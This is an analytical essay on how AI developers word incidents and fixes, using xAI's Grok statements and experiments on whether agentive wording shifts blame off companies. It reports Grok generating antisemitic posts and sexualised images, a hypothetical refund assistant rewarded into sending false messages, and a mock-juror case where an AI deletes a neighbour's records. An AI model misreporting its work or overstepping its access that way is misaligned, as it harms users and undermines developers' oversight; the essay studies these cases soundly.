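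The text did not reliably show the company's position. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* notes that when another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one just as readily. That reply dismissed the image as "just pixels", told critics to "deal with it" and was signed "Unapologetically, Grok". Techdirt also cites a *Wired* review that, days after the headlines about a fix, counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

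The journalists are responsible for that mistake. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, quotes a fellow reporter, Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for colleagues with no other reply to print. But they could all have truthfully written "xAI refused to comment". Reuters later changed its headline.

xAI had nevertheless made the mistake more likely. When it apologised for an earlier incident in July 2025, it posted the apology on Grok's account, so reporters had already seen that account carry a genuine company statement. Using one account for both the company's announcements and the chatbot's output is a bad practice, whatever the reason for it.

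The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* goes further, saying that headlines treating the bot's text as a substitute for accountability are "exactly what xAI wants". The company may well have welcomed such headlines, but nothing shows that it arranged or hoped for them. According to Tech Policy Press, xAI sent the three-word reply to almost any query, which suggests contempt for the press more than a plan to let the chatbot take the blame. The Present Age also lists "lapses in safeguards" among xAI's usual excuses, but in the January case that phrase came from the chatbot, so the article apparently falls into the confusion it criticizes.

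xAI did not launder its agency through the apology, because laundering requires the company itself to hide its part in events. A user requested the apology, the chatbot generated it and the press spread it. xAI was still responsible for what Grok published, and it made the chatbot part of the cause by letting it fulfil requests without anyone reviewing the results. Rubel and colleagues would probably add that this implied the results were acceptable, as they argue about Facebook's unsupervised advertising system. xAI also failed to account for what had happened, but it did so by refusing to answer, which is stonewalling.

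X's own statement comes closer, and arguably meets all five conditions. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety team ended the company's silence on 3 January, without an apology for what Grok could do. The team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Those people deserve blame, but a person who uploads an image already has it, whereas Grok made these images, with a feature that the company had launched days earlier. The comparison hides the company's contribution by implying that Grok only transmits what users bring to it.

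It also describes Grok as a tool and the users as the only ones who act. People who want to stop companies from blaming their models often recommend this wording, because a tool cannot be blamed, but here it shifted the blame to the users.

The headlines and the statement did not prevent legal claims against the company. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reported that July on an expanded class action, still awaiting a court's approval, in which young girls accuse X and xAI of building tools for making such images and of obstructing police investigations. It is impossible to know whether the company would have faced more pressure in January without the talk of an apology.

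### A "code path" made of sentences

The July 2025 incident is the better test of repair descriptions because xAI explained itself. Grok had praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the statement in which xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and identified the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". The update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that xAI removed the "deprecated" (outdated) code and published Grok's new system prompt.

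According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the faulty code consisted of plain-language instructions. They told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and they led it to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Most readers would take "faulty code" to mean a technical fault, but people had written these instructions and once wanted Grok to follow them. The new prompt still tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

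The claim that the update was independent of the model is correct about where xAI made the change, but it omits that the model was also part of the cause. Instructions produce antisemitic posts only if the model responds to them that way. How it responds depends on its training, and The Decoder notes that outsiders know little about how xAI trains Grok. They therefore cannot check whether repairing the instructions was enough.

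The five conditions give a mixed result when applied to this statement. xAI was responsible for the chatbot and accepted this by apologising. It had made the instructions part of the cause by installing them. Words like "deprecated" and "upstream" present the instructions as a leftover that nobody intended, and if that counts as a morally relevant quality, the third condition is also met. The phrase "code path" then obscures a decision about what Grok should be willing to say.

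On the other hand, xAI revealed the offending instructions and published the new ones. The Decoder could criticise the fix only because it could read both. A determined reader could find the human decision that a casual reader would have missed, so this is a much weaker case of laundering than the chair's committee. There is also no evidence that xAI chose its words to deflect blame, and engineers often write like this about their own mistakes. But the lack of evidence about motive does not settle whether this was laundering, because Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional.

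Technical language can therefore hide a decision at least as well as agentive wording can. Nissenbaum's list of barriers already implied this by including bugs alongside the scapegoated computer. People think of bugs as an unavoidable hazard of software and tend not to ask who could have prevented them. A vague description of a repair may therefore suggest that there is no culprit, whereas describing the fix as reform gives the public the wrong kind of culprit.

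A few days later xAI described another problem quite differently. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation of why Grok 4, its newest model, looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI wrote that "the model reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion" and then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order "to align itself with the company". This wording presents the model as an agent with a motive. It is also more informative than "a code path upstream", because it identifies a tendency outsiders can test by asking Grok about other controversial subjects. But it does not explain what in xAI's training or instructions produced the tendency.

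xAI and X seldom blamed the model for Grok's failures. When Grok inserted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" into unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change. In July it blamed outdated instructions, and in January 2026 X blamed users. Musk came closest to blaming the chatbot in July, when he said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", but that also blames users. Other companies may behave differently. A rule requiring the company to name the decision behind each failure would have changed nearly all of these statements, whereas a rule against describing models as agents would have changed very little in them.

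## Experiments on whether wording moves blame off the company

Even if companies seldom blame their models, journalists and users often write as though a model had acted alone, which might lead readers to blame the company less. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to the first three steps of the worry: that people see the model as an agent, that they then hold it responsible, and that they hold the developer less responsible as a result. Humanlike descriptions often increase the blame people put on an AI system. The evidence that they reduce blame on the company is much weaker, and all of it concerns descriptions of AI systems and incidents, not of fixes.

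### Naming the person who did it

The research began with accidents that involved no AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave each of 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. One account described each mishap as something a customer, Mrs Smith, did ("she toppled the candle"), while the other described it as something that happened ("the candle toppled"). Students who read the first account blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

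In a second study, the researchers told 179 students how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The wording still changed the payment they proposed by $153 on average, so it did more than change how guilty she seemed.

The third study is more relevant to companies because it included one, the broadcaster CBS. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. The researchers asked 589 people to divide the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, and those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. The difference held even among people who had watched the video. Nearly all of the extra blame came from chance, which got 34% with the first wording and 43% with the second, while Jackson's share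 hardly changed. Participants also said how much Timberlake, Jackson and CBS should have been fined, and the wording affected only Timberlake's fine.

When a sentence makes an AI model the doer, the company that developed it is in roughly the same position as CBS. On this evidence, agentive wording can add blame to the doer without taking any from a company in the background. But participants had read that a court dismissed the real fine against CBS, and more than half of all the fines they proposed were zero, so the fines for CBS had little room to fall.

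Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies. They got the same results in English, but in Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, followed up with more accident stories and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on the penalty in any. So an effect found with one story may not hold for another.

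Only experiments that randomly assign wording can show that it affects blame, because people also choose words that fit what they already think. In the records of London's Old Bailey court, cases with the phrase "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, compared with 70% for "it broke". As Fausey and Boroditsky point out, the defendants in the first group may have been guiltier. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* found that people who watched an event and thought it was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs, as in "broke it". A journalist who writes that a chatbot lied may already have blamed the chatbot.

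### From the person to the machine

Readers already see Mrs Smith as someone who can be blamed, but wording about an AI system first has to make them see it as an agent, which is step 1 of the worry. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, used judgement tasks and eye tracking and found that agentive wording can do this, especially for readers who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. Experience may weaken the effect. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes a study in which factory workers thought an industrial robot more humanlike when the text called it Paul and said that it "waits patiently" during lunch. A similar study with technology students found no difference.

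Step 2, from seeing an agent to holding it responsible, has better support. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told some participants about an AI program that had put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Others read about the same program with a biography that described it as Tay, a 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Those who read the biography blamed the AI more, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Mello and colleagues gave 430 people descriptions of a home assistant as highly, slightly or not at all humanlike, and also found that humanlike descriptions increased the blame on the AI. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* cites a similar finding about credit, in which people gave an AI system more responsibility for a painting when the text described the system as an agent instead of a tool.

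These descriptions are often far more humanlike than anything in a company's notice. The AI programs in Joo's second study scored only 3.03 out of 7 for having a mind even when they were described as having a dog and a favourite film, compared with 2.31 without those details. A notice saying that a model "has learned to be honest" would probably have a smaller effect. Humanlike wording also doesn't always shift responsibility. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* had participants read about wrong medical advice that cost a user money, and found no significant difference in their judgements of responsibility between humanised and mechanical descriptions of the AI adviser.

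### Dr. A.I. and the company that made it

Petersen and Almor tested step 3, whether blaming the model reduces blame on the developer, more directly than anyone else. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished the study and could recall the main facts. Each student read a paragraph about "Dr. A.I.", a language model released by a company called Health A.I. In the story, the model recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold, several people went to hospital, and one died.

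In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" and then "made an error". In the instrument version, it "was designed to provide" advice based on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Only the agent version called the recommendation an error, so the versions differed in more than grammar. Both ended with the families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which reminded every reader that the company might be to blame.

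The students then rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100. The averages were:

| Who was responsible | Agent version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average, students held the company slightly more responsible when the text presented the AI as the agent. Yet the paper concludes that such wording "influences all people to consider the companies which create them less responsible".

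That conclusion comes from a regression, a statistical model of how the ratings varied with several things at once. Petersen and Almor trusted it more than the averages because many students had chosen round numbers such as 0, 50 and 100. The model included the wording, the students' own ratings of their experience with AI, and an interaction term, which allows the effect of the wording to depend on experience. In simplified form:

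company rating = a + b × (agent wording) + c × (experience) + d × (agent wording × experience)

The effect of the agent wording is then b + d × experience. The number b alone is the effect where the model's experience variable equals zero, which is not the average effect. Suppose the agent wording lowered the company's rating by 12 points for a quarter of the students and raised it by 8 points for the rest. A regression could correctly give a negative effect at one level of experience even though the average rating rose by 3 points. The real model predicts the order of the ratings instead of points and uses the logarithm of experience, but the same reasoning applies.

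A negative coefficient and a higher average can therefore both be correct, but the claim about "all people" is much harder to reconcile with the averages. If the agent wording had lowered the company's rating at every level of experience, it should have lowered the average too, because experience by itself had almost no correlation with students' ratings of the company.

The published coefficients do not fit the claim either. The coefficient for wording is negative (z = −2.01, where z is the estimate divided by its standard error), and the coefficient for the interaction between wording and experience is positive (z = 2.42). With opposite signs, the effect of wording should shrink and eventually reverse as experience grows, but the paper reports a stronger effect among more experienced students.

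The way the model labels the two versions may explain this. Its coefficients for the AI's rating have the same pattern of signs, and the paper reports that agent wording raised that rating among less experienced students. If the labels are the same in both models, agent wording also raised the company's rating among the least experienced students and lowered it among the more experienced. That would fit the averages, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or below. It would also mean that the least experienced students blamed both the AI and the company more after reading the agent version. This is only an inference from the signs, but the data are public and a reanalysis could settle it.

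The result would be fragile even without this puzzle. The published p-value for the effect on the company is .036, but a z of −2.01 gives about .044, which is close to the usual cut-off of .05. Petersen and Almor also chose their final model after comparing several, and they used the ratings of the AI, not those of the company, to check whether their sample was large enough. A rough calculation from their averages gives a 95% confidence interval from 5 points less responsibility for the company in the agent version to 11 points more. A study this small cannot rule out a modest shift of blame in either direction, so it should carry little weight on step 3.

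### What a correlation between ratings can show

Mello and colleagues report what looks like stronger evidence in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. Their 430 participants read six descriptions of a home assistant doing good and bad things, then rated the responsibility of several parties, including its creators. People who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. The researchers call this strong evidence that responsibility is displaced from one to the other.

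The correlation is large, but it compares people with one another, not versions of the text. The researchers controlled which description each person read but not whether that person was inclined to blame machines or companies, and people probably differed in this before they read anything.

An invented case with four readers shows how this could produce the same findings with no shift at all:

| Reader | Description | Blame on the AI | Blame on the company |
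|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Plain | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | Plain | 20 | 80 |
| Cara | Humanlike | 90 | 20 |
| Dan | Humanlike | 30 | 80 |

The humanlike description raises the average blame on the AI from 50 to 60, but the company's average is 50 under both descriptions, so the wording has not moved blame off the company. The two kinds of blame still have a correlation of almost −1, because Ann and Cara tend to blame machines while Ben and Dan tend to blame companies.

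Wording shifts blame off the company only if people who read the humanlike description blame the company less on average. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution* also did not find this. People who saw deeper human qualities in the AI adviser blamed the healthcare platform less, but the wording alone had no significant effect.

### Ratings that can rise together

Joo ran three studies, and the company's blame fell in only two of them. The difference probably lies in how participants could answer.

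In the first study, 180 people read about incidents modelled on real ones, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much the AI had a mind, on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, the AI's share of responsibility was about 4 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 points lower. This was again a correlation, since participants formed their own impressions of the AI.

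The second study, with Tay and the vaccines, assigned the descriptions at random and had 163 participants rate each party separately. Blame on the AI rose, but blame on the company, the programmer and the government did not fall. It rose slightly, though not significantly.

The third study went back to having participants divide 100% of the blame. All 101 participants read about an AI program that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, but for half of them the program was named Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. The text also described what the company, the programmer and the company's AI management team had done. Participants gave Tony a larger share of the blame than the nameless program, and they gave the company a smaller share when the program was Tony. But both differences were only just significant in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a change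 in the predicted direction. In the usual two-tailed test, the p-value for the difference in the company's share would have been about .09.

When people must divide 100% of the responsibility, as in Hohenstein and Jung's phone-message experiment, assigning more to one party leaves less for the others. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, found that when students rated operators, developers and AI systems after automation failures, the ratings added up to more than 100%. The researchers see this as a sign that the students were not wholly rational. But it is reasonable if the students were thinking about causes, which need not add up to a fixed total.

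Asking people to split blame by percentage is useful for deciding how to divide damages, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asks mock jurors to do this. Asking them to rate each party separately is more useful for deciding whether to be angry with a company or demand an explanation from it. The experiments that used separate ratings give no good evidence that humanlike wording makes people expect less of the developer.

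### General talk about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the wording of general texts about AI affects how people later judge particular incidents. They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages taken from news articles, press releases and white papers about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Each text had two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

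Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. The researchers compared how much the average rankings changed in each group.

The researchers analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the results are three times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary non-significant result, a Bayes factor like this can count as evidence that an effect is absent or very small. For the developer's responsibility, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of humanlike language, both for language models and for recommendation systems. For the AI's responsibility, they also favoured no effect when the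 data for the two technologies were combined, but were inconclusive for language models alone.

The two versions of the text about recommendation systems differed in roughly the way that concerns critics. The humanlike version described the systems themselves as influencing what people buy, while the other described companies as using the systems to do so. Naming the companies made no detectable difference to how responsible participants held developers.

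To check that a single session could change anyone's mind, Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of developers did not change either, with a Bayes factor of 3.27 in favour of no change. The changes in attitude show that participants took in what they read, but not that the ranking would have detected a shift of blame.

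A ranking can also miss small shifts in blame, because someone who blames the developer a little less than before, but still more than anyone else, gives the same answer. Every group judged the same scenarios, in which the chatbot "gives incorrect information", so the experiment did not vary the description of the incident itself. The researchers add that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter across a large population, and that repeated exposure might have more influence than one session.

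### Where the designs differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | What people read | How they answered | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | One incident, in agentive or instrumental wording | Separate ratings | Slightly higher average with agentive wording, but the paper's regression claims a decrease |
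| Mello and colleagues | Six actions by a more or less humanlike assistant | Ratings of several parties | Negative correlation with blame on the AI |
| Joo, second study | One or two incidents, with or without a biography for the AI | Separate ratings | No significant change |
| Joo, third study | One incident, with or without a personality for the AI | Shares of 100% | Lower, but only just significant in a one-tailed test |
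| Hou and colleagues | Several pages about AI in general | Ranking of three parties | Evidence for no effect |

A company's notice is most like Petersen and Almor's texts, since it is short and concerns a single incident. The null result of Hou and colleagues does not rule out an effect of such a notice, because general articles about AI are a different kind of influence.

Talking to a chatbot may affect how people see it more than reading about one does. In a separate study by Mello and colleagues, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language, and those with the more humanlike one trusted it more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024), the 954 people surveyed trusted fictitious AI products no more overall when the descriptions were humanlike. Both studies measured trust rather than blame, so the comparison is only suggestive.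 But a customer who has spent an hour with an assistant that says "I" and apologises may already see it as an agent, whatever the company later writes.

### An experiment on the fix itself

These experiments all vary how a text describes an AI system or its actions, not how a company describes the correction, so they don't test the effect of reform descriptions. Unlike the Dr. A.I. story, a reform description comes from the company, which says that the problem is over and credits the model with improving.

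The refund case could serve as the basis for a test. The two notices invented for it earlier differ in two ways at once, because one describes reform and leaves out the developer's decision, while the other describes repair and states the decision. An experiment would need to separate these, with four notices:

| | Developer's decision left out | Developer's decision stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reform description | "Our assistant was dishonest about refunds. It has now learned to tell the truth." | "We taught our assistant to be dishonest by rewarding it for closed tickets. It has now learned to tell the truth." |
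| Repair description | "A fault in our assistant caused false refund messages. We have now corrected it." | "We caused false refund messages by rewarding our assistant for closed tickets. We have now corrected the fault." |

Every participant would read the same neutral account of the missing refunds, then one notice chosen at random. A fifth group would read no notice, because any announcement of a fix might soften people's anger. If critics of reform descriptions are right, the developer should get less blame in the top row than in the bottom row, even when the notice states the developer's decision. If the main problem is that notices leave out human decisions, blame should differ much more between the columns than between the rows.

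Participants should rate how much they blame the model, the developer and the shop separately, and then divide the cost of compensation between the developer and the shop. They should also say whether they expect more false messages, whether they want an outside audit, and what evidence of the fix they would ask for. These answers matter because someone who thinks the model has been reformed might blame the developer as much as ever and still stop asking questions.

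The study would have to be larger than most so far. If the ratings varied as much as in the Dr. A.I. experiment, detecting a difference of 5 points out of 100 between two notices would require about 330 people per notice. The study should also use several incidents, since the effect of agentive wording on blame has varied from story to story.

In a second round, researchers could tell the same participants that the corrected assistant had begun to invent delivery dates. Readers of the reform notice might blame the model for relapsing. Or they might blame the developer more than readers of the repair notice do, because the developer had promised them an honest assistant and not just a new scoring rule.

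## Where blame goes when the model cannot bear it

A model blamed for a relapse cannot pay compensation, resign or go to prison. In a lawsuit, somebody else has to take on the model's share of the fault, or the victim bears the loss. Outside court, blaming the model may have no effect, unless people accept retraining as its punishment and stop asking for anything more.

### Mock jurors with and without the AI

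The experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* followed blame from an AI system to the people and companies around it. Its 199 American participants acted as jurors in two of four invented cases, each with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shares the recordings online. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who pays to free her from a kidnapping that never happened.
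- A man with a kidney condition follows a diet that a friend got from an AI system, ignoring its warning to see a doctor first. He also fasts, as the friend suggested, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on the upload, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It makes room on a shared server by deleting a neighbour's business records.

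In every case, the company that deployed the system had also developed it. Participants first learned to count something as fault only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, the participants divided the 100% again among the other three.

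Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Across all cases, participants blamed the AI in 97 of 389 judgements. They blamed it much more often for the leaked novel (40%) and the deleted records (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet (just under 10%). The researchers had written the first two cases so that the company helped to cause the harm, and the other two so that it did not. Participants therefore blamed the AI more often when the company was also at fault, which is where a shift of blame would matter most. The cases differed in other ways too, so the company's role may not explain the difference.

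Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the records and saw no need to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A different participant gave the AI 20% for revealing the novel but said that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

### Three ways to reassign 15 points

Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked novel in the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor who uploaded it and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, each did something different with its 15 percentage points.

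One participant gave all of the AI's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares (each share divided by 85 and multiplied by 100), and wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but cut the company's to 30%, even though there were now 15 more points to assign.

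The researchers use the term blame leakage for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. They measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share:

absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)

This always equals the AI's share minus whatever the company gained. Proportional leakage allows for people who simply cross the AI off the list and scale up the rest:

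rescaled share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's rescaled share) + (user's new share − user's rescaled share)

For the three participants, the results in rounded percentage points are:

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 | | |
| Full absorption by the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | | 0 | −8 |
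| Proportional rescaling | 12 | 47 | 41 | | 8 | 0 |
| Leaking result | 25 | 30 | 45 | | 25 | 17 |

The −8 means that the company took on 8 points more than rescaling would have given it.

If everyone bears only their own share of the $100,000, the company pays $55,000 after full absorption, and the author has an uncompensated loss of $10,000. After rescaling, these figures are $47,000 and $12,000, and in the leaking result they are $30,000 and $25,000. If the law instead left 15% of the blame with the AI, nobody would pay that $15,000. The author would then be $25,000 short, as in the leaking result, even though nobody had blamed him any more than before.

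### How often blame leaked

Absolute leakage occurred in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. Blame leaked only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 (27%) of 95 judgements, excluding two in which participants had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to rescale. The researchers ignored changes of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's share where that was larger.

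The 73% figure counts anything short of full absorption by the company as leakage. The researchers give arguments for that standard, such as that the law adds an employee's share of fault to the employer's, but they don't fully commit to it. Someone who rejects it will see nothing wrong with rescaling, which is also how American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay.

Rescaling also has a flaw. The participant who gave the AI 65% for deleting the records apparently gave the company nothing. Since multiplying zero still gives zero, rescaling would give all 65 points to the victim and the user, and the proportional measure would record no leakage. It therefore misses the jurors who most clearly let the AI stand in for the company, so 27% isn't simply the more cautious of the two figures.

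Both percentages exclude the judgements in which participants didn't blame the AI, which made up three-quarters of the total. Proportional leakage occurred in about 7% of all 389 judgements. The experiment had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of these participants may have changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's removal. Forgetting is an unlikely reason, because the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers.

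The study does not show that humanlike wording leads people to blame an AI system. In the deleted-records case, the text said the AI "assumed" the old data was irrelevant, but everyone who judged that case read the same wording.

How much leakage costs a victim also depends on who can pay. If the editor in the leaking result had no money, the author would collect only the company's $30,000. The researchers propose making companies and users who were careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable, which would let the author collect the full $75,000 from the company. He would still recover nothing for the 15 points of blame that had leaked to him.

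One objection to such a rule is that jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay. In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how various liability rules would turn their percentages into money. They seldom changed an answer enough to cross a rule's threshold (10 of 258 judgements, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group), although on average their answers shifted slightly in the victim's favour.

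Each case involved only one company. In the refund case, people who first blamed the model could also shift that blame to the online shop, which cannot retrain it, or to customers who didn't check their bank statements. The developer, which chose the reward, might then be blamed even less.

### Blaming a machine without seeing a mind in it

At the end of the study, participants rated how well the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves, and how much those systems could feel pain and pleasure. Both ratings correlated at most weakly with how much fault participants had put on the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings.

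This is a problem for the worry about reform descriptions, which depends on people blaming a model because they have come to see it as an agent. These participants had just learned a test of reasonable care, and some may have simply applied it to the AI's output as they would to a person's conduct. If so, people would still blame a company's models even if it removed every humanlike word from its notices, and some of that blame would still leak.

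The finding is inconclusive because participants rated their everyday AI systems, not the ones in the cases. The ratings of planning and self-control were also not very reliable, which tends to make correlations look smaller. General beliefs about machine minds seem to predict poorly who will blame a machine, but describing a particular AI as humanlike can still increase blame on it, as it did in Joo's experiment with the vaccine queue.

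### What people expect punishment to do to a machine

People who blame a machine often want to punish it as well. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* asked 3,315 Americans about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. Only reform scored above zero (0.55), while retribution scored −0.89 and deterrence −0.75.

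Participants who had more faith in reform were no keener to punish AI (a correlation of −0.02), whereas those who had more faith in deterrence (0.34) or retribution (0.28) were. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that reform may be the crucial part of people's wish to punish AI. Perhaps people who think a machine can learn from its mistakes see no need to punish it. Retraining is the nearest thing to reform that a model can undergo, but it serves deterrence and retribution worst, so these results may offer developers little comfort.

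Participants wanted to punish the machine, but they also wanted to punish the people and companies behind it. They rated each party separately and judged that everyone who might be liable under existing law, including the manufacturer, was responsible and deserved punishment. The researchers leave open whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish the machine. The more important question for reform descriptions is the reverse, whether people want to punish a developer less after hearing that it has corrected its model.

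People's survey answers may also differ from their behaviour. *People may punish not blame robots* studied reactions to a robot that admitted wrongdoing, much as a chatbot might apologise. People who watched the robot on video were sometimes willing to punish it, but those who met it in a laboratory did not want to blame or punish it. A machine's confession may therefore have more effect on people who deal with it directly than on those who read about it in the news.

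### The satisfaction gap

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports experiments in which people punished machines for moral wrongs but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished humans. Follow-up studies replicated some of these findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice" compared with punishing humans. They tested two possible explanations, one based on punishment as a message to the wrongdoer and the other on punishment as retribution. Retraining looks like a weak punishment on either account, because a model is usually thought neither to suffer from a change to its weights nor to take it as a reproach.

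Eng and Yam compared machines with humans, but the usual alternative to blaming a model is to blame a company, and punishing a company can also leave people unsatisfied. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* contrasts two cases. Toyota paid a $1.2 billion fine for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, and people still demanded tougher sanctions. The drug company Valeant paid about an eighth as much for overcharging patients, and people seemed more content. The paper suggests this was because Valeant's chief executive lost his job, which gave the public "a tangible source of suffering". Two cases prove little, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, people who want somebody to suffer for an AI incident will find a corporate fine almost as unsatisfying as a retrained model, and will want to know which executive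 approved the launch.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) uses the term "satisfaction gap" for the possibility that the legal response to harm from AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. This could happen whether the law punishes the AI system or a human in its place. Conditioning the system with negative feedback, which is close to what retraining does, may seem too mild, while punishing the developer may seem to miss the culprit. For the latter point, the paper draws on Mulligan's *Revenge Against Robots*, which argues that victims cannot simply decide to take satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

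The paper is a research agenda with no experiment of its own, so nobody knows how large the gap is. But Ungless and colleagues cite an older study in which people discovered that a computer program had cheated them when dividing some money. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. This is hard to reconcile with the survey in which people rejected retribution against machines. People may deny wanting revenge on a computer but still give up money to get it when they are angry.

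Ungless and colleagues also defend punishment that has no effect on the machine. It can express condemnation, which may relieve victims, and clarify what standard AI systems should meet, which may influence the people who build them. They warn that it could encourage people to see the AI as more capable and humanlike than it is.

### Retraining in place of accountability

After an incident, retraining can directly change how the model behaves, which no fine or resignation does. If the new behaviour carries over to other situations, retraining the refund assistant protects future customers better than punishing anybody would.

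Retraining the model does very little of what people usually mean by holding a company to account. The customers in the refund case still don't have their money, and they still don't know why nobody checked the payment records. Retraining costs the developer something, but it needs a working product and would probably have paid for the retraining anyway. Similarly, fixing the accelerators would not have counted as punishing Toyota. Other developers also learn little from a correction that costs no more than ordinary maintenance, unless the developer explains in its notice which decision went wrong.

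The case for condemning a model publicly doesn't help much either. Condemnation sets a standard for developers when it comes from a court, a regulator or the public. When a developer announces that its own model was dishonest and has improved, the same organisation makes the accusation, decides the penalty and confirms that it worked.

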